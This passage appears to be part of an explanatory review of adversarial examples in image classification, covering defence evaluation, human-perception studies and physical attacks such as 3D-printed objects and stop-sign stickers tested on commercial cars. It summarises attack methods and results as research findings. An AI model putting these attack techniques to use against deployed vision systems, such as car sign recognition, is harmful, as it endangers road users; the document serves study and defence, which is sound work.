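Under the formula, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. The previous leading method had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6%, while the earlier network of 267 million parameters had reached 70.7%. The largest run reached 73.7%.

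| CIFAR-10 network, budget of about 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step gradient attack |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 20-step gradient attack |
| TRADES loss, generated images, 79 million parameters, 2024 | 93.1% | 71.6% | AutoAttack |
| TRADES loss, generated images, largest run, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

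AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the improvement since 2019 is larger than it appears in the table. Clean accuracy rose too, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that much of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the training methods.

These gains took a great deal of computation. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the largest run used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train a model that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then available. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of their largest run.

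They also looked for the cause of the ceiling. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that had defeated the best network. By the team's criteria, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the object named in the original label. In 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

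The agreement between the two figures may be partly luck, because there were only three labellers and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The labellers also made mistakes on the unaltered pictures. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the perturbed versions, which implies that 300 to 400 of their roughly 950 errors would have occurred without any attack. Still, the study shows that some of the gap to 100% comes from a budget that lets an attack change what is in the picture.

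### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can also score well by making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the three-input classifier rounds each input to the nearest tenth before computing its score. A tiny change to an input no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker who uses the gradient of the classifier without rounding, with ε = 0.16, arrives at (0.34, 0.36, 0.14). The classifier rounds this to (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) and computes a score of −0.5. Without rounding, the score would be −0.26, so here the defence makes the error worse.

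Defensive distillation had failed in a similar way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that such failures were common. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on hidden or distorted gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the perturbation budgets the original papers set.

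| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 46% | 47% |

The rows use different image sets and budgets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

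Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is again zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass, to get the network's actual output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. Using the approximation in both directions works much worse, because the attack then targets a different network.

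Random resizing and padding also hinders attackers, because a gradient computed for one random choice may not help with the next. Attackers can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random choices. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

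PixelDefend is a purification defence, meaning that it tries to clean an image before classifying it. It uses a generative model to search near the input for a more probable image. The search chains together so many operations that the gradient through it becomes vanishingly small. But a purifier is supposed to return an image close to its input, so the attack computed the gradient as if the image had passed through unchanged. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no extra protection.

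Defense-GAN, another purifier, replaces an image with the closest one that its generative model can produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the model could produce, and even a perfect purifier would leave those unchanged. The actual purifier was imperfect and altered them, so a second attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which clean an image in many steps and often add random noise as they go. A high score for such a defence is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack handles both the long computation and the randomness.

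The effect of purification also depends on whether it comes before or after the attack. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, note that JPEG compression can remove part of a perturbation when applied after the attack. When they compressed the images first, a single-step attack reduced a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy to 8.5%, compared with 23.4% without compression. Some of that difference may come from the compression itself, which discards detail the classifier could have used.

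### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because it lacks a useful gradient:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** More steps should find perturbations at least as harmful, so the longer search has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker with the parameters can do everything an outsider can, and more.
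- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture altogether.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.**
- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.**

The thermometer paper's own results showed the second sign. Its white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while perturbations computed on a different, adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%.

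The five signs on the list can indicate that a defence hides its gradients, but their absence does not prove that the defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might miss some cases, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network.

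### Attacks designed for one defence

The usual advice after these failures was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of how the defence works. Almost no papers on defences included such a test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been through an adaptive test. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. In most cases the defended network was no more robust than an undefended one.

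The stronger attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others attacked only part of the system, or maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the network closer to a wrong answer. For example, an attack that maximises the change in a network's internal activity may achieve this without changing the predicted label.

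Several papers had combined a new defence with adversarial training and reported that the two worked better together. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with the thermometer result, the explanation is that training with a weak attack never exposes the network to the perturbations that a strong attack will find.

All but one of the original teams confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so their thirteen failures out of thirteen are not a reliable estimate of how often defences fail in general. The nine papers from 2018 are better evidence of that because they were all the accepted papers of their kind. The two that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training.

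### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the disagreement about defences comes from differences between attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested one TRADES network with several attacks at the same budget. It kept 81.6% accuracy under L-BFGS, 61.4% under DeepFool, 56.6% under 20 gradient steps and 56.4% under 1,000. The L-BFGS figure, though accurate, would have greatly overstated the network's robustness if reported alone.

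*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack to give every defence the same demanding test. It combines four attacks:

- two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a ratio of raw scores that stays the same when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant;
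- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on images 3 to 6. Each leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 40%. Using different attacks also guards against hidden gradients, since Square Attack doesn't use gradients and can succeed when the others fail. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so a designer cannot weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

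A stronger attack can lower measured accuracy substantially. One network in "Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio" had 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the better test but slower, and Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes five to ten times as long.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It also lists each defence's accuracy under the most successful attack anyone has reported. This second figure is needed because AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defence, and a designer can build one that happens to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot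 be automated", but AI agents able to read a paper, study its code and write an attack may yet prove them wrong. If so, re-testing would take much less work, but an agent's failure to break a defence would still not prove that it is sound.

### Reading a table of results

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports test results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L ranked in the top 24 on RobustBench's ImageNet list in February 2025. All four networks were trained against a three-step attack and tested on the same random sample of 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

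| Measure | Swin-L | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.7% | 78.8% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack | 63.9% | 61.7% | 52.2% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 62.3% | 60.1% | 49.7% | 42.2% |
| Size, in millions of parameters | 196.5 | 197.8 | 86.6 | 44.5 |

With 1,000 images, each tenth of a percentage point is one image. ResNet-101 got 290 images wrong before any attack, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 288. For Swin-L, the numbers were 203 and 174. Under attack, Swin-L therefore kept 78% of its correct answers and ResNet-101 kept 59%, so Swin-L's better clean accuracy explains only part of its lead.

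The 100-step attack overstated ResNet-101's robustness by at least 4.3 points, but Swin-L's by only 1.6. A small difference between the two attacks is reassuring because it means the extra methods found few additional images that fool the model. A still better attack might find more, so 62.3% remains an upper bound on Swin-L's robust accuracy for this sample.

Some differences between networks are also too small to interpret. A score near 60% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the 2.2-point gap between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L could be due to the choice of images. The 20-point gap between Swin-L and ResNet-101 is too large for that, but Swin-L has more than four times as many parameters and trained for longer on more heavily varied images, so the table can't show how much of its lead comes from its design.

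These scores also can't be compared with the 73.7% on CIFAR-10, where the budget was twice as large, the images were much smaller and there were ten classes instead of 1,000. Each score applies to one norm and one budget. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this among the main weaknesses of adversarial training. An attacker outside the test can use a different kind of change. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites an attack that shifts an image's hue and saturation but preserves its brightness. This attack can reduce a convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

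## Experiments with human observers

Researchers who measure robust accuracy count it as an error when a model changes its answer on a perturbed image, assuming that a person's answer would stay the same. The results of experiments testing this assumption depend heavily on how long people see the image, which answers they can choose from, and which network was used to generate the perturbation.

### A brief look

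Experimenters can't compute the gradient of a human brain, so they have to compute perturbations on other models and rely on them transferring to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They used an ℓ∞ limit of 32 brightness steps, far above the usual 4 or 8. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to classify it, such as "cat" or "dog".

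Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so a rise in errors alone would be weak evidence that an adversarial perturbation misleads people. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation is just as large, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright one fooled them on 57 to 89%.

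People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase in this experiment at 4 to 9 percentage points. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the upright perturbation.

In another condition neither button was correct. For example, people saw an airplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the perturbation's target more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. Loss of image quality cannot easily explain this, because it gives no reason to prefer one wrong answer to the other.

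Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They therefore concede that some of the original effect may come from perturbations covering useful parts of the image.

### A longer look at smaller changes

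Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 brightness steps. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its visible content could not favour either one.

The best-controlled of these experiments used photographs that showed neither class in question. For example, observers might see two versions of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to choose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Anyone who just preferred the sharper picture would have chosen the same one in both cases.

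Averaged over the four budgets, people followed the perturbation 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With only 2 brightness steps, they followed it in 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations followed it in 85.3%. If all other choices were random, these rates would mean that the perturbation determined 4 in every 100 choices for people and about 71 for the network. The human effect is reliable only because several hundred people made 96 choices each.

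Participants who had to label a single altered image made few errors, even at 16 steps. The experiments therefore show a slight bias that appears when nothing else favours either answer. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that perturbations can contain patterns that predict a class, and suggests that people respond weakly to some of these patterns. People also judged perturbations computed on transformers to be more like the target class than those computed on convolutional networks. This may be because the transformers' perturbations contained more edges.

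### Guessing the machine's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could guess which wrong label a network had given an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that an algorithm had built from scratch to make a network classify them with high confidence as, for instance, "bagel". In the first of eight experiments, people chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's label 74% of the time.

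For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data, and it was much less impressive.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
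| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer models of objects with altered textures, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the task with 48 labels, a participant had to match the network's label on only 2 of 48 images to beat chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network by this measure.

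Dujmović and colleagues also varied the incorrect labels that people could choose from. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time across ten patterns. When the alternatives shared visible features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, against 25% expected by chance. For an orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", for example, these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The drop suggests that many people had been eliminating implausible labels rather than recognising an object. But the researchers chose the similar labels by eye for their resemblance to the images. Such labels make the task harder and random ones make it easier, so neither percentage is a general rate of agreement between people and networks.

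How often people agreed with the network also depended on the images. People agreed with it much more often than chance on one set of patterns, but less often than chance on another set that the same algorithm had made for the same ten classes. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images, on which people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

These experiments provide little evidence about the small perturbations used in most attacks. The altered patches sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target object, and the digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda.

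### Perturbations from robust networks

Elsayed and Veerabadran and their colleagues showed people perturbations from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary ResNet50 with adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine kinds of animal.

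With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 3 led people to give an answer other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When a perturbation targeted a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect at the same budget. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not work either.

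A change with an ℓ2 norm of 30 shifts each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps if all values change equally. This norm is roughly five times the largest possible when each pixel value can change by at most 4/255, but much less than the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people can recognise objects despite random noise of this size, so the direction of the change mattered more than its size. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

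It is debatable whether these people were mistaken. If most viewers see a bird after the change, "bird" may now be the right label, just as some perturbed images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study no longer clearly showed the original object. The experiment is better evidence that adversarial training makes a network depend more on patterns that people also use than it is evidence of human error. The match was incomplete, since people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a separately trained copy of the network did.

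### What "imperceptible" can mean

Researchers may call a perturbation imperceptible because people cannot detect it, or because people still give the picture the same label. Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations that people could notice, and pointed out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the perturbation to be imperceptible. If it did, no adversarial examples could exist for people, because changing someone's answer means changing what that person perceives.

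Detection has to be measured separately, and the result depends on the task. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people checked 25 altered and 25 unaltered images for signs of tampering. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 brightness steps and 27.4% at 8. These rates also depend on viewers' caution, since more cautious people flag fewer images, altered or not. Sen and colleagues' participants, who could switch back to the original, typically noticed smaller changes.

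*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, used a pilot experiment to check that its small perturbations were below the threshold for noticing noise. Many papers on attacks assume this without testing it. At the perturbation limits usual for photographs, there is better evidence that people keep the same label than that they fail to notice the change or are unaffected by it.

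### Images on which robust networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues' results might suggest that robust networks divide images into classes much as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with controversial stimuli, images designed to make two classifiers give different answers. In earlier experiments with small images, people tended to agree more with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones. But when both networks were adversarially trained, the images were often unrecognisable. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, could produce.

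1. Choose two of the four adversarially trained classifiers already compared under AutoAttack. Assign each a different class from a list of eight, such as "lion" to one and "race car" to the other.
2. Give the generator 130 numbers. Two set the mixture of the two classes, and the other 128 determine the rest of the picture.
3. Compute −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car), where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. If both are 0.9, the result is 0.21. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 2.41.
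4. Adjust the 130 numbers to lower this result, for up to 500 rounds. The search uses only the classifiers' outputs, so hidden gradients cannot mislead it.
5. Repeat from different starting points and keep the three pictures for which the lower of the two probabilities is highest.

With 6 pairs of classifiers, 56 ways to assign two different classes, and 3 images for each combination, this procedure gave 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit, choosing between the two assigned classes and stating how certain they were. Each image received ten judgements.

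| Source of the prediction | Agreement with individual participants |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to divide them from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images made with the other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 robust classifiers not used to make any images | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants | 85.0–86.8% |

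In the first row, the four classifiers match human answers 50% of the time on average because of how the experiment was designed. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so every human response matches exactly one of them, and the pair must average 50%. All four classifiers appeared equally often, so their overall average must also be 50%. It would be 50% even if every classifier agreed with people on nearly all other images, so it doesn't show that the classifiers are poor predictors of human answers in general.

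Reznik and colleagues reply that any single classifier could have scored above chance. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9%. They are right, but the other three would then have averaged about 38%. The actual scores show that none of the four clearly matched people's choices better than the rest.

The same arithmetic limits what two further results can show. The classifiers also scored close to 50% on images where all ten people agreed, and on answers that people marked as certain. These results rule out human indecision as the explanation and show that the classifiers can contradict a clear human consensus, but they don't show how often that happens elsewhere. On a measure that also used confidence, the two convolutional networks matched people only weakly, scoring 0.10 and 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match.

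The 17 other classifiers provide the stronger test, because nothing in the procedure prevented them all from agreeing with people. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than two people agreed with each other (95% confidence interval: 11.9 to 16.0 points). The highest rate for any of these classifiers was 73.2%. Two of these classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with a person.

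The 17 classifiers' agreement with people was not reliably related to size, clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. With so few classifiers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate relation. The results show that adversarial training is not enough for human-like classification. But Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinarily trained networks on these images, so the results cannot show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people.

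The two studies are compatible because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generated pictures may be far from those photographs. A network can be sensitive to some of the same things as people and still place the boundary between "lion" and "race car" differently.

The search also kept the pictures that divided the original classifiers most sharply, so the 14-point gap does not estimate the gap for everyday photographs. The other 17 classifiers were trained on the same kind of photographs as the originals and may share some of their weaknesses. Most photographs of lions contain nothing that suggests a race car, and people and networks would probably agree on them far more often. The 90% disruption rate that Gaziv and colleagues found likewise applies only to perturbations that an attack selected from all those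 within the budget.

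## Physical objects and commercial systems

An attacker with an image file can set every pixel value exactly, but an attacker trying to fool a camera can change only the object in front of it. The pixel values then also depend on distance, angle, light and the camera. Researchers have built objects that fool laboratory classifiers under these conditions, but similar attacks have mostly failed against the sign recognition in commercial cars.

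### What a camera does to a perturbation

A perturbation printed on an object can vanish when the camera is farther away. If it raises one pixel value by 4 brightness steps and lowers the one beside it by 4, both printed pixels can fall on a single pixel of the camera's sensor, which records their average, so the changes cancel out. Turning the object moves the printed pixels to positions for which the attack never computed a gradient. Printers also reproduce colours slightly wrong, and a sensor may not register very small changes.

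Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how well attacks survive printing and photographing. They printed original and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. A program cropped each picture and passed it to the classifier, Inception v3. The attacks were white-box and made no allowance for the camera. They used single sign steps, repeated sign steps, or repeated steps towards the class that the network considered least likely. Each row of the table comes from 102 randomly chosen images, less a few that the program could not crop.

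| Attack and ℓ∞ budget in brightness steps | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographed altered prints | Accuracy on photographed unaltered prints | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Single step, 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% | 46.7% |
| Repeated steps, 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, 4 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% | 52.4% |
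| Towards the least likely class, 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Towards the least likely class, 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

With a budget of 16, the repeated-step attack reduced accuracy the most on the digital files, to 1%, but the least on photographs of the printed images. With a budget of 4, it had almost no effect on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values. Attacks that fooled the network with high confidence were not more likely to survive. Among images that the repeated-step attack had caused the network to misclassify with at least 80% confidence at a budget of 16, printing and photographing undid 60% of the attacks, compared with 40.4% for random images.

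"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" concludes that an attacker using a single step of size 16 could expect about two-thirds of the photographs to be misclassified. That figure is correct, but the classifier also got a fifth of the unaltered prints wrong, so the perturbation accounts for about 43 percentage points. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of those made with repeated steps. Loss of fine detail therefore seems to disrupt attacks more than changes in lighting do, at least when the camera faces the page.

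### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the camera by including its effects in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered image x′ that works on average over many random transformations t, such as rotations, changes of light and added noise:

maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

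Here y is the target class, x is the original, d approximates the colour difference that people would see, and λ sets the penalty for a visible change. At each step, the program draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves x′ in the average direction. For a solid object, x is the pattern on its surface, and t produces a picture of the object from some angle and distance.

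Suppose one surface pattern gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. A search that used only the front view would select the first pattern. The new search averages the logarithm of the probability over both views, which gives −2.3 for the first pattern and −0.5 for the second, so it selects the second. Attackers also averaged over random choices to defeat the defence that randomly resized and padded images.

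In simulation, the method worked on flat images under 96.4% of random transformations, which included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. For solid objects seen from any angle, the average was 83.4%, with wide variation between objects and targets. Athalye and colleagues then used a colour 3D printer to make a turtle meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball meant to pass for an espresso. For these objects, the simulation also included printing errors, camera noise and light from half to double the normal brightness. They photographed each object 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. Inception v3 had always recognised the unaltered prints.

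Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The photographs show that an object can fool a classifier from most directions, but the researchers tested only two objects and had the classifier's parameters. An attacker who wants robustness to more kinds of transformation also generally needs a larger perturbation, and some of the researchers' perturbations were plainly visible.

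### Patches and stickers

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can change pixels by any amount within a limited area. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a patch that covers part of a picture and works on average across different photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. The patch doesn't depend on a particular scene, so an attacker can print it without knowing where it will be used.

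In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also inserted patches at random places in ImageNet photographs, using 400 photographs for each patch size, and found the computed patch far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. Brown and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to a picture of several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. If so, a system that labels each object separately should still find the banana.

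The evidence that the patch works outside the laboratory is thin. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Its colours had not been adjusted for printing, which may partly explain the weak result.

Road signs are harder to attack than objects on a table because a car's camera views them from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed alterations to a stop sign that would make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. They averaged over real photographs of signs and simulated changes, penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce, and confined some of the alterations to areas shaped like graffiti or abstract art. One of their two classifiers recognised 17 types of American sign, and the other recognised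 German signs plus the American stop sign.

They tested each alteration from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For some alterations, they also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the intended speed limit.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Frames from the moving car |
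|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers recognised nearly every unaltered stop sign, so the stickers caused the errors. But Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers, used the classifiers' parameters in the attack, and cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When a program did the cropping less precisely, the American classifier labelled signs with the abstract stickers as the intended speed limit 70% of the time and the German one 60%, although at least 90% of the answers were still wrong. A car's system must also find the sign in a whole street scene before classifying it.

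### Traffic signs in commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs designed without access to a commercial system's parameters consistently fooled that system in real driving. Because one success doesn't show how many other systems would fail, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The cars were from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling brands in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belongs to which car.

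Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had hidden physical signs from models other than those used to compute them. One was Eykholt and colleagues' method. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked on laboratory models about as well as the original papers had reported, or better. They computed each attack on two sign detectors, which gave six versions, and attached the printed patches to stop signs and 25 mph signs in an empty rooftop car park. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

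| Car and sign | Attack versions that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate between models of 51.6%. Both worked on all three drives, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Laboratory transfer rates therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on which car.

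The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A car that remembers signs is much harder to hide a sign from, because it only has to recognize the sign once, but it is easier to deceive with a false sign. Suppose a car has five independent chances to read a sign, and an attack works at each with a probability of 50%. The attack would hide a real sign all five times with a probability of only 3%, but would make a false sign register at least once with a probability of 97%.

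Wang and colleagues tested how much this could explain by rescoring attacks on six laboratory detectors that had not been used to compute them. The average success rate for hiding a sign was 39.1% when they averaged over distances, as earlier papers had done, and 12.6% when they assumed a memory like the cars'. Even with access to the detector's parameters, two of the three attacks hid the sign at most 6.6% of the time.

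However, memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed in the car park. Car 1 did not remember stop signs and still resisted all six versions, while both successful attacks were against a car that did remember them. Commercial detectors probably also differ from the laboratory ones in ways that stop attacks from transferring. Wang and colleagues could not examine the cars' software to check this, but they could rule out stored maps, because no map would have included their temporary signs.

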